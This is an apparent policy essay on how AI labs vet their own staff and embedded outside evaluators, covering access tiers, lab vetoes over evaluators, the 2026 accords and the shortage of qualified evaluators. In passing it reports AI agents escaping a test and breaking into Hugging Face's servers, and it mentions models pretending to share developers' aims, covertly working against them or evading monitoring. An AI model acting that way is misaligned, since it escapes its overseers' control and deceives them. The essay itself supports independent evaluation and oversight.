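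Suppose the lab offers Carla a job testing whether unreleased models can help someone make a biological weapon. She passes the basic checks in two days and starts work, but for the next three weeks she can use only released models. She can still write test questions and learn the lab's methods. Meanwhile, an investigator asks about her travel, family and foreign contacts, and she says that a foreign service has mentioned her parents. The lab admits her to the sensitive tier, keeps her off projects that the service would particularly want, and gives her a named person to call if it contacts her again.

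If the tests involve controlled technology and Carla needs an export licence, she also has to stay off that part of the work until the government grants one, even if she has passed the lab's own review. The lab should tell her this before she accepts the job, because she may wait months and could reasonably prefer another offer.

A year later Carla applies for a post that involves copying model weights. She keeps her current access during the deepest check, which takes three months. Her new manager cannot grant her critical access early, and the computer system blocks it until someone outside the manager's team records the decision. If there is a delay, the lab gets less work from her, but the weights are not exposed.

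With 20 people a year joining the critical tier, about five would be waiting at any time. If the lab required a government clearance that took 148 days, that number would rise to about eight. If the lab also doubled the tier from 60 people to 120 in a year, about 24 would be waiting, and the original 60 would have to do the critical work while training the newcomers. Managers would then be tempted to move posts to a lower tier without reducing the access that came with them.

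The tiers work only if the lab's systems enforce them. The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* describes how anybody at OpenAI with access to the code can see the details of many projects. In a lab like that, a basic-tier engineer has much of the sensitive tier's access without its checks. Job titles can also be misleading. An executive's assistant may never open a model but can hear who the company's partners are and what it plans to release, so private meetings belong in the sensitive tier.

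The lab also has to decide what happens to people who fail. If the deepest check wrongly flags 5% of harmless people, it will wrongly flag about three of the 60 in the critical tier. Someone refused critical access could usually stay in the sensitive tier, unless the investigator had found something that would matter there too. Because the employee would lose a promotion rather than a career, managers would find it easier to act on a doubtful result.

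## Admitting outside evaluators into a lab

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access to internal systems. Labs used outside testers long before they embedded any. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and outside teams tested GPT-5 for abilities such as planning laboratory work and evading oversight. A tester can do much of this by sending a model questions and studying its answers. An embedded evaluator may also read training records and question the people who built the model, so admitting one carries some of the same risks as hiring an employee.

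Employee-like access is access comparable to that of an employee who does similar work. In October 2026, METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described what this would ideally include. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's proposal that evaluators get the same code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. Employees who assess risks can see far more than sales staff can, and this sets a minimum for evaluators' access. It also sets a limit, because these employees usually have no need to copy the model weights, so evaluators need not be able to copy them either.

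### The organisation and the person

When a lab brings in outside evaluators, it first chooses an organisation to contract with, then decides which of that organisation's people to admit. Expertise, independence and the ability to keep secrets matter in both decisions, but the evidence for them is different for an organisation than for a person.

An organisation has enough expertise if its team members can cover the question together, so a biologist who cannot program may be useful beside a colleague who can. But each person has to know when a test or tool is giving a wrong answer. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated. They had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to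 AI agents. Less experienced investigators might have believed these agents' output, which was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators.

A person's independence depends on who owns and funds their organisation, and also on their own savings, their family and where they hope to work next. David, the invented recruit whose wife owns shares affected by his safety decisions, could work for an independent nonprofit and still have a conflict of interest.

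A lab's secrets can leak through an evaluator's computers as well as through its staff. In August 2026, METR disclosed two notable security incidents from earlier that year. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models. Investigating METR researchers' finances would probably not have prevented the theft. A lab can avoid relying on an evaluator's computers by supplying its own. OpenAI did this in a pilot with METR and Redwood from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each organisation sent one researcher, who was accompanied on site and used a device that never left the building.

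### Conditions from Anthropic and from evaluators

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had employee-like access to its systems, and published four criteria for evaluators of its most advanced models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) lists them as expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes recognising when an evaluation has failed, for instance because a model is pretending to share its developers' aims. Independence means holding no stake in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Meeting the last two criteria depends mostly on Anthropic, which grants access and permission to publish.

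A month earlier, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to all frontier labs. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and control what they write.
2. Each lab should embed several organisations with different views and expertise.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak to the lab's board without a filter.
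4. Labs should not retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that survives them.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the lab's own highly privileged employees.

The letter's signatories included the chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and a member of METR's policy staff, though everyone signed in a personal capacity. They know the work well, but their employers stand to gain from better terms.

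The two sets of conditions differ on money. The Forum would bar evaluators that a frontier lab owns or governs, and those that do other significant business with a lab. It would also bar any payment that depends on the findings, but would allow a flat fee. Under Anthropic's criterion, a flat fee could still disqualify an evaluator if it made up half of the evaluator's income, because the evaluator would then depend on the lab financially.

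The Forum and Anthropic also differ on what a lab may withhold. The Forum allows a lab to withhold sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. Anthropic withholds customer data and legally privileged information. It also withholds the architecture of its models, because evaluators may later work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them. Anthropic's four criteria include nothing equivalent to the Forum's conditions on retaliation and on using several evaluators, although Anthropic is working with more than one organisation.

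The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is older and requires less. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model's most serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. Such a search could be a public call open for 20 working days. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The company must give them adequate access, information and time, but does not have to embed anyone.

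None of this settles who should approve the individual researchers. The code's requirements concern the evaluator's qualifications, and the Forum's letter leaves the choice of people open.

### The agreements of late 2026

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact some details, but the evaluators can publicly dispute the redactions. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR was the only evaluator in it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic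 was also arranging evaluations and adversarial tests with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations taking part. Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will assess the tests OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

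The table lists the terms of each arrangement. A dash marks a detail not given in Transluce's announcement or in press accounts of the other agreements.

| Evaluator | Team size | Duration | Who pays | Who approves individuals | Access to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | – | – | – | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, except in defined categories |
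| SecureBio at Anthropic | – | Review of one chapter | – | – | – |
| Accenture (Faculty) at Anthropic | – | – | – | – | Still under negotiation in October |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | – | – | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names |
| METR at OpenAI | – | – | – | – | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | – | 6 weeks | Transluce accepts no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI | Researchers OpenAI has approved in advance |
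| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | – | – | – | Works with OpenAI's researchers, who are the main audience for its findings |

Transluce gives the clearest account of how a lab approves individual evaluators. It writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI must review and approve each embedded person before the pilot, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI has similar power over members of the other research teams "in many cases". Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the magazine's account matches Transluce's on this point.

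Goodfire has the weakest claim to independence. In the newsletter essay *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its main task is to help OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator that might one day be for sale still has a reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer. The lab's employees would not have this worry about a nonprofit. Goodfire is therefore a poor choice to tell the public whether OpenAI is safe, though its work is no less useful for fixing models.

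A large consultancy such as Accenture may have other business with a lab, or sell services that use the lab's models. If that business were significant, the Forum's first condition would rule Accenture out, however good Faculty's testers were.

### The September pledge

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think OpenAI's November programme falls far short of this, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators have very narrow assignments, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team,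 the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to get official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

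Ahmad may be right about the programme's depth, but that does not show that OpenAI kept Altman's promise. Transluce, which has reason to present its agreement favourably, writes that its access is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assignment would be narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had engaged credible evaluators without being forced to, but thought the programme plainly failed to meet the pledge.

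A pilot can reasonably start small, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. If evaluators still cannot speak freely to staff by then, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the limits are temporary.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who are allowed to question staff learn little if the staff are afraid to answer. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the dismissals, said the company had accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by passing material to an outside safety organisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

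Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents were thinking.

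Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three researchers wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies that he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warned that other employees would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

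OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They did not say what the three had shared. They said the company forgives good-faith mistakes and was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

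Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, because an employee may believe that a document is safe to share after removing some details, while the company believes that what remains is still secret. The dispute is then over where confidentiality ends and who decides. Letting the employee decide means that a careless or dishonest person can give away trade secrets and call it safety work. But if the company decides afterwards and gives no details, employees cannot know what they may safely tell an evaluator.

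Anthropic's arrangement with METR avoids some of this uncertainty because staff may share anything outside the excluded categories. OpenAI's list of approved employees is also clear and may protect the people on it, but it gives everyone else a reason to say nothing. Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing rumours as fact, but OpenAI may decline to confirm something embarrassing that an employee reveals. Apollo can then disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

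### Whether the lab should have a veto

A lab has good reasons to want a veto over each evaluator. It would suffer most from a leak of its secrets, and if a leaked model or method helped somebody build a weapon, the public would blame the lab for letting the evaluator in. A government could also hold it responsible for showing controlled technology to the wrong person. An evaluator's employer, like a hiring manager, may overlook a warning sign because it wants its best tester on the job.

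Labs also worry that evaluators could carry information to rivals. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that evaluators and labs were discussing whether lab employees should watch embedded teams, and whether someone embedded at one lab should be barred from working at another at the same time. Even an honest researcher who has learned why one lab's method failed cannot forget it when advising another. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. To limit the risk, METR's team embedded at Anthropic does not share that work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

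OpenAI has said that labs and assessors should disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure does not stop an evaluator from going straight from one lab to its rival. A cooling-off period, a fixed wait between two jobs, would prevent this, but it would worsen any shortage of qualified evaluators. If evaluators had to spend six months away from other labs after every six-month assignment, the same number of embedded assessments would need twice as many people.

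The argument against letting a lab veto evaluators is that the lab would be choosing its own examiners. It could get a gentler report by rejecting the people most likely to write a harsh one, without bribing or threatening anyone. Suppose there are 20 qualified evaluators, five of whom would publish a damaging conclusion when the evidence is borderline. If an evaluating organisation picks six of the 20 at random, there is a 13% chance that none of the five is on the team. If the lab can first reject three of those five, the chance rises to 40%.

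A veto can also affect people the lab never rejects. Evaluators who hope to come back next year may soften their conclusions, and an organisation that expects a refusal may not nominate a known critic.

Redactions make the choice of evaluators more important. In November, METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. If he is right, readers will often have to trust the evaluators' judgement without seeing all the evidence, and they will have less reason to if the lab chose evaluators who were friendly to it.

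### An ex-employee, a critic and a shareholder

Three more hypothetical people show when a veto would help and when it would do harm. All three work for a respected nonprofit that a lab has agreed to admit, and have the necessary technical skills.

Elena worked at the lab until eight months ago. She knows which internal tests are unreliable and whom to ask about them, so she may find problems that a stranger would miss. But she may still own shares in the lab, or have to judge a system she helped build. The lab will suspect her of wanting revenge if she left on bad terms, and the public may suspect her of protecting her friends if she left on good ones. She could sell the shares and stay off her old projects for a year, and the nonprofit could pair her with someone who has never worked at the lab. The lab should be able to insist on those conditions, but not to exclude her for life.

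If METR hired Korbak and sent him back to OpenAI, the company could object that it had found he broke its rules on confidential information, which is a recognised ground for screening. Korbak could reply that OpenAI was again punishing him for his safety work. Outsiders could not judge between them unless an independent person examined the evidence.

Farid, a prospective evaluator, has written for years that the lab is reckless. He has no debts, holds no shares, and has never leaked a document. The lab may fear that he has already made up his mind. An evaluator who has praised the lab for years may have done the same, but the lab is unlikely to object to that person. Farid's colleagues can guard against prejudice by settling on their methods before they see the results and by publishing any disagreement within the team. The lab has no good reason to reject him, and his approval of a safety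 measure would persuade more sceptics than anyone else's. The lab would have a reason if he had published another company's secrets, because that would be evidence of how he handles confidential material.

Grace, an outside evaluator, owns shares in one of the lab's rivals. She could profit by writing a damaging report or by passing a useful technique to the rival. The lab is right to refuse to admit her until she sells the shares. The rule should also cover shares in the lab itself, which would tempt her to write a favourable report. It needs an exception for small indirect holdings, since many pension funds will own shares in these companies if they go public.

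The lab can therefore fairly object to Grace and set some conditions for Elena, but it has no fair objection to Farid. An unrestricted veto would let it refuse all three without explaining why. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI may screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which would cover Grace and perhaps Elena. But Transluce does not say that OpenAI must approve everyone who passes that screening, so Farid might still be refused.

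### Limiting the veto

A lab could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing every ground on which it may refuse an outside evaluator, and telling the evaluator's organisation which one applies. It would not have to publish names or details. The list should expressly rule out public criticism of the lab as a ground, because a manager determined to exclude a critic could otherwise describe the criticism as a risk to confidentiality.

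Evaluators could also report how often and why a lab refuses the people they nominate. Transluce will publish which extra access it requested and what OpenAI declined. It could do the same for people, for example by reporting that it nominated eight researchers and OpenAI refused two, both for conflicts of interest. Such reports could show whether a lab tends to reject its harshest critics. If a lab rejected three of the 20 evaluators in the earlier example and all three were among the five harshest, the probability of that happening by chance would be less than 1%. If it rejected only one evaluator, and that person was among the five harshest, the probability would be 25%, which would prove nothing. Because embedded teams are small, somebody would have to combine figures from several labs and years. Even then, the figures would miss critics whom nobody dared to nominate.

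A right of appeal would help in individual cases. Transluce can take disagreements about its conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or it can go to the committee directly. The committee is independent of the company's managers but belongs to the organisation whose models Transluce is assessing. A panel with one member chosen by the lab, one by the evaluators and a third by those two members would be more convincing. It would have to decide within days, since a six-week appeal would last as long as Transluce's entire pilot.

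If a third party vetted outside evaluators, the decision about whether they were a security risk would not rest with a lab that wants a good report. A government agency or a specialist firm could check each evaluator once and tell every lab whether the person had passed. Evaluators would not have to repeat the same checks, and the company they are assessing would not see their private information. A government could still abuse its power by refusing a critic, and a private firm that depended on labs for business might defer to them. The third party would also need to explain its reasons to the evaluator wherever secrecy allowed, because this kind of vetting is also prone to mistaken identity and bad data.

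Anthropic compares embedded evaluation to banking, where regulators station their own examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that the regulator, not the bank, chooses those examiners. Until a public body chooses the evaluators for AI labs, the best available arrangement is to have a third party make security decisions, settle conflicts of interest under a published rule, and have the lab take any other objection to an independent panel. The lab would still control its devices, rooms and logs, and that control protects its secrets better than knowing an evaluator's opinions does.

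### Matching the checks to the access

Evaluators need different levels of vetting depending on their access. One who only sends questions to a model poses little more risk than a customer, unless the answers themselves are dangerous. An evaluator who can search the lab's code could do as much damage as an employee. The following scheme illustrates how a lab could adapt the graduated vetting described earlier for its own staff to evaluators.

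| What the evaluator can do | What a leak could reveal | Checks before access |
|---|---|---|
| Question a model through an ordinary interface | Weaknesses in its safeguards; some dangerous answers | Identity, confidentiality agreement, declaration of interests |
| Read the model's raw reasoning, training records and internal test results | How the lab trains and tests its models | Also references, foreign contacts and business ties |
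| Search code, use internal systems and talk freely to staff | Methods and plans across many projects | The same checks as an employee with equal access, plus a fresh declaration for each assignment |
| Copy weights or switch off safeguards | The model itself | The deepest check available to the lab |

Few evaluators should be given the access in the last row. They can usually run experiments on a model inside the lab's own systems without being able to take a copy away, and lab staff can switch off a safeguard for a test. Evaluators who test a model's knowledge of biological or chemical weapons need closer vetting at any level of access.

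These checks take little work. If a check for sensitive access takes an investigator six hours, as in the earlier example of a lab with 3,000 staff, vetting six evaluators takes 36 hours, or about a week's work. The delay matters more, because a three-week wait would use up half of a six-week assignment if vetting started on the first day, and a three-month check would outlast it. Labs and evaluators should agree on names early and keep a few extra people vetted in case somebody falls ill or fails the check.

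Escorting evaluators can sometimes replace more thorough vetting. The researchers OpenAI escorted in the summer could do less harm than people with unrestricted access to the building, and they still found several new vulnerabilities in its monitoring system. But employees are less likely to speak frankly with an escort in the room. A better compromise is to watch how evaluators handle documents but let them interview staff in private, as METR has proposed.

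Evaluators with less access to a lab should be as free to publish as those with more. At Anthropic, first-tier evaluators see the least but need approval to publish, whereas METR sees the most and does not. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship with the company. Their inexperience is a reason for Anthropic to comment on drafts and correct mistakes, but not to require approval. Evaluators with little access also have fewer secrets to reveal, and Anthropic could protect those with the same narrow redactions it applies to METR.

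## Building a larger pool of qualified evaluators

A lab can keep a few extra evaluators vetted only if the field has some to spare. METR, probably the best-known evaluating organisation, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In late 2026 governments and companies began promising many more outside assessments than this small field had ever carried out. If evaluating organisations recruit quickly to meet the demand, they will face the same temptations as a police force or an airport security agency during a hiring surge.

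### What the new rules ask of an auditor

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company promised to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls and monitoring worked as intended. The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard reported in *US AI accord*, and leaves the companies to agree on standards at regular meetings. Its four commitments do not define independence or set qualifications for the auditor, so a company could keep its promise by hiring a friendly firm with little experience of AI.

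On 9 September California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which lets the state recognise some auditors as "independent verification organisations". From January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law on AI, according to a law firm's summary published on Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. This rule may not cover a test of whether a model deceives its developers if no state law requires the company to prevent such deception.

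To register, an auditor gives the state a description of its services, a written procedure that refers to recognised standards, and a list of any relevant certifications. The summary mentions no exam or minimum experience. The state judges competence only when an auditor seeks voluntary recognition under SB 813. An earlier version of that bill, which the California State Assembly analysed, defined a verification organisation as an auditor that a state agency had designated as having "demonstrated expertise".

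AB 1405 is stricter about independence. Auditors may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not assess their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the matter under audit at the same company in the previous 12 months. KERO's *California creates independent AI auditors*, a local television report, also describes a ban on auditors taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The law firm's summary does not include that rule, which would address the risk that an auditor goes easy on a company in the hope of working there.

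David would probably have to turn down a Californian audit because of his wife's shares, while Anna, who left the model weights exposed, could probably register.

Neither Californian law requires companies to have an audit. A company may still want one because it can reduce the company's legal liability for harm its AI causes, but that also gives the company a reason to look for an auditor who will find no problems. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, a year before California's register becomes compulsory. California may also make audits compulsory. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November Newsom published recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep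 AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

### How many evaluators there are

Evaluators have much more money than they did two years ago. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The two figures are not strictly comparable, since donors may spread their commitments over several years. But if METR spends $500,000 a year on each member of staff, including pay, computing and overheads (an invented figure), $71 million would support 50 people for nearly three years.

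Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do the work of particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million of new funding in August. Even if nobody left, nearly three-quarters of its staff were new. Its growth adds fewer embedded evaluators than employees, because testing a model's professional work is different from investigating how a lab trains and monitors the model. Apollo Research, which also has a team at OpenAI, is another small organisation.

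Governments also employ evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, at least twice METR's full-time workforce. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, lists it among government teams that are typically small and overextended.

If each of the six companies that signed the accord hosted two embedded teams of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, they would need 72 evaluators at a time. That one METR team already takes up more than a tenth of METR's full-time staff. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field was "not robust enough right now".

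### Whether people or access are scarcer

Judging by these numbers, the main constraint seems to be a shortage of qualified people, but METR used to think that access mattered more. More staff would not have solved the problems it had when it tested early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Many people assumed that METR had audited these models, but it said that it had not. It had worked under a confidentiality agreement, with no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its results would affect a decision to release a model. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks), and OpenAI released a more capable version than the one METR had tested.

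METR's staff acknowledged at the time that they could not promise every leading lab a thorough evaluation at short notice. But they thought labs' limited willingness to share access and information was the bigger obstacle, especially for work that would take little of METR's time, such as having an employee embedded in a lab to observe its procedures.

The number of useful assessments depends on whichever is scarcer, the places labs offer or the evaluators qualified to fill them. If labs offer 20 places and there are 50 qualified evaluators, training 30 more adds no useful assessments until labs offer more places. If labs offer 72 places and there are still only 50 qualified evaluators, 22 places go unfilled, and offering more would not help.

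The pledges of 2026 have brought the field closer to a shortage of people, but they have not removed the older constraint, which is how much companies let evaluators do. At Anthropic, where METR has employee-like access, a shortage of trained people may soon limit further work. OpenAI accepted a narrower assessment than METR had proposed, so METR was presumably ready to do more than OpenAI allowed.

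Access also affects what an evaluator can discover. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on the day of the accord, argues that testing only the finished model would have missed the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Some serious risks arise while a lab uses a model internally before release, and others depend on the lab's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Even so, hiring more people to test finished models would not close the gap the paper describes.

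The two shortages also make each other worse. People learn to investigate a lab's training runs mainly by seeing some, so a lab that waits for more qualified evaluators before opening up keeps people from getting the experience they need to qualify. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) take seriously the objection that the evaluators do not yet exist, but argue that delay could entrench poor practices. They propose starting with the most capable models and the riskiest uses, which would need fewer evaluators.

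To provide better evidence, labs could publish how many requests for access they refused each year, and evaluators could publish how many invitations they declined because they had nobody suitable to send.

### Europe's medical-device certifiers

The European Union has tried to raise the standard of private assessors while manufacturers were waiting for them to approve devices. To sell a high-risk medical device such as a pacemaker, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices. Most notified bodies are private, and each manufacturer chooses and pays its own.

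In March 2010 French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Several hundred thousand women worldwide had received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system. The EU's Court of Justice recorded in a 2017 judgment that TÜV had visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and January 2008, always by appointment. In that time it never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. The records might have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

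The EU responded by vetting the notified bodies more strictly. From 2013, experts from the European Commission and other member states joined each national authority's assessments of these bodies, so a lenient authority could no longer decide alone. Over the next few years the number of notified bodies fell from about 80 to fewer than 60. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 then required every notified body to apply again if it wanted to continue.

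The new regulation also sets standards for individuals. Device reviewers need a relevant degree or equivalent qualification and four years' professional experience, including two in designing, making, testing or using the devices or technology they review. The notified body must record which kinds of device each person may assess. Its auditors must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years.

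The EU now had stricter assessors but too few of them, as the table shows.

| Date | Bodies approved under the new regulation | Event |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 0 | The regulation enters into force |
| January 2019 | 1 | The first body wins approval |
| May 2021 | About 20 | The regulation starts to apply, a year late because of the pandemic |
| October 2022 | – | Manufacturers have made 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates |
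| January 2023 | 36 | The European Commission proposes more time |
| March 2023 | – | The EU extends the main deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk |
| 2025 | About 50 | Manufacturers are still moving devices to the new rules |

By October 2022 manufacturers had received about one certificate for every four applications, and most of their old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. The EU extended the deadline to prevent shortages in hospitals. Many devices therefore stayed on sale under the older, weaker approvals for years longer than planned. The notified bodies that closed may well have deserved to, but the EU had not made sure that enough better ones could replace them in time.

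A state that makes AI audits compulsory before there are enough good auditors would face the same choice between stopping products and postponing the rule. It might also quietly accept bad auditors, which the EU avoided. In the PIP failure, TÜV checked the paperwork PIP chose to show it, on dates PIP knew in advance. An AI evaluator who sees only documents the lab has selected, or tests only the model the lab supplies, could make a similar mistake.

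A few hundred good evaluators might be enough for AI, since there are only a handful of frontier labs, whereas thousands of manufacturers needed device certificates. But an AI audit becomes outdated much faster. A breast implant that passed a test last year should still pass if the manufacturer has changed nothing, while a lab may have replaced its model several times since its last audit.

The most important difference is that device assessors have established standards to work from, including an international standard for breast implants. AI evaluators agree much less on what to test and what the results mean. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make test results informative about situations outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said researchers had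 not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively, and that systems of several interacting agents were harder still.

An official cannot certify an evaluator just by checking that they ran the right test if researchers disagree about which test that is. The European rule on experience would not transfer either, because nobody would qualify if California required four years of work as an embedded evaluator. Tlaie and Farrell cite Europe's device rules as evidence that outside assessment is feasible, but those rules took years to work even with much firmer standards.

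### Ways to add evaluators

Governments, labs and evaluating organisations could expand the pool in at least six ways. Each could let in people who lack the skill to find problems or who have a reason to overlook them.

| Method | How weak evaluators could get in | How captured evaluators could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Accredit organisations | The accreditor checks documents instead of work, or the best staff leave afterwards | Each lab hires the most lenient accredited organisation |
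| License individuals | The exam tests outdated methods | The first licence holders write the exam and exclude their critics |
| Train apprentices | One expert approves too many trainees | Trainees adopt their teachers' loyalties |
| Second staff from labs | Labs lend the people they can most easily spare | Secondees expect to return to the lab |
| Keep a government reserve | Officials treat a clearance as proof of skill | Reservists work for the lab under investigation |
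| Use large consultancies | A few experts win the contract and general auditors do the work | The firm sells the lab other services |

A recognised body could accredit evaluating organisations as competent and independent, which could spare each lab from judging every organisation separately. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, wants governments to license verification organisations. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large labs for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". But TÜV had official approval when it certified PIP, so a licence does not remove the paying client's influence. Anthropic is paying Accenture's AI business directly for its work, but has said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Pooled funding would help only if somebody other than the lab also chose the evaluator.

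An accreditor could measure competence before standards are agreed by planting ten flaws in a model and its training records, then counting how many a team finds. If a good team has an 80% chance of finding each flaw and a weak team has a 50% chance, a pass mark of seven would admit about 88% of good teams and 17% of weak ones. The accreditor would need new flaws for each test, and could plant only the kinds it had thought of. It should also repeat the test when an accredited organisation's leading researchers leave, because the remaining team may be less skilled than the one that passed.

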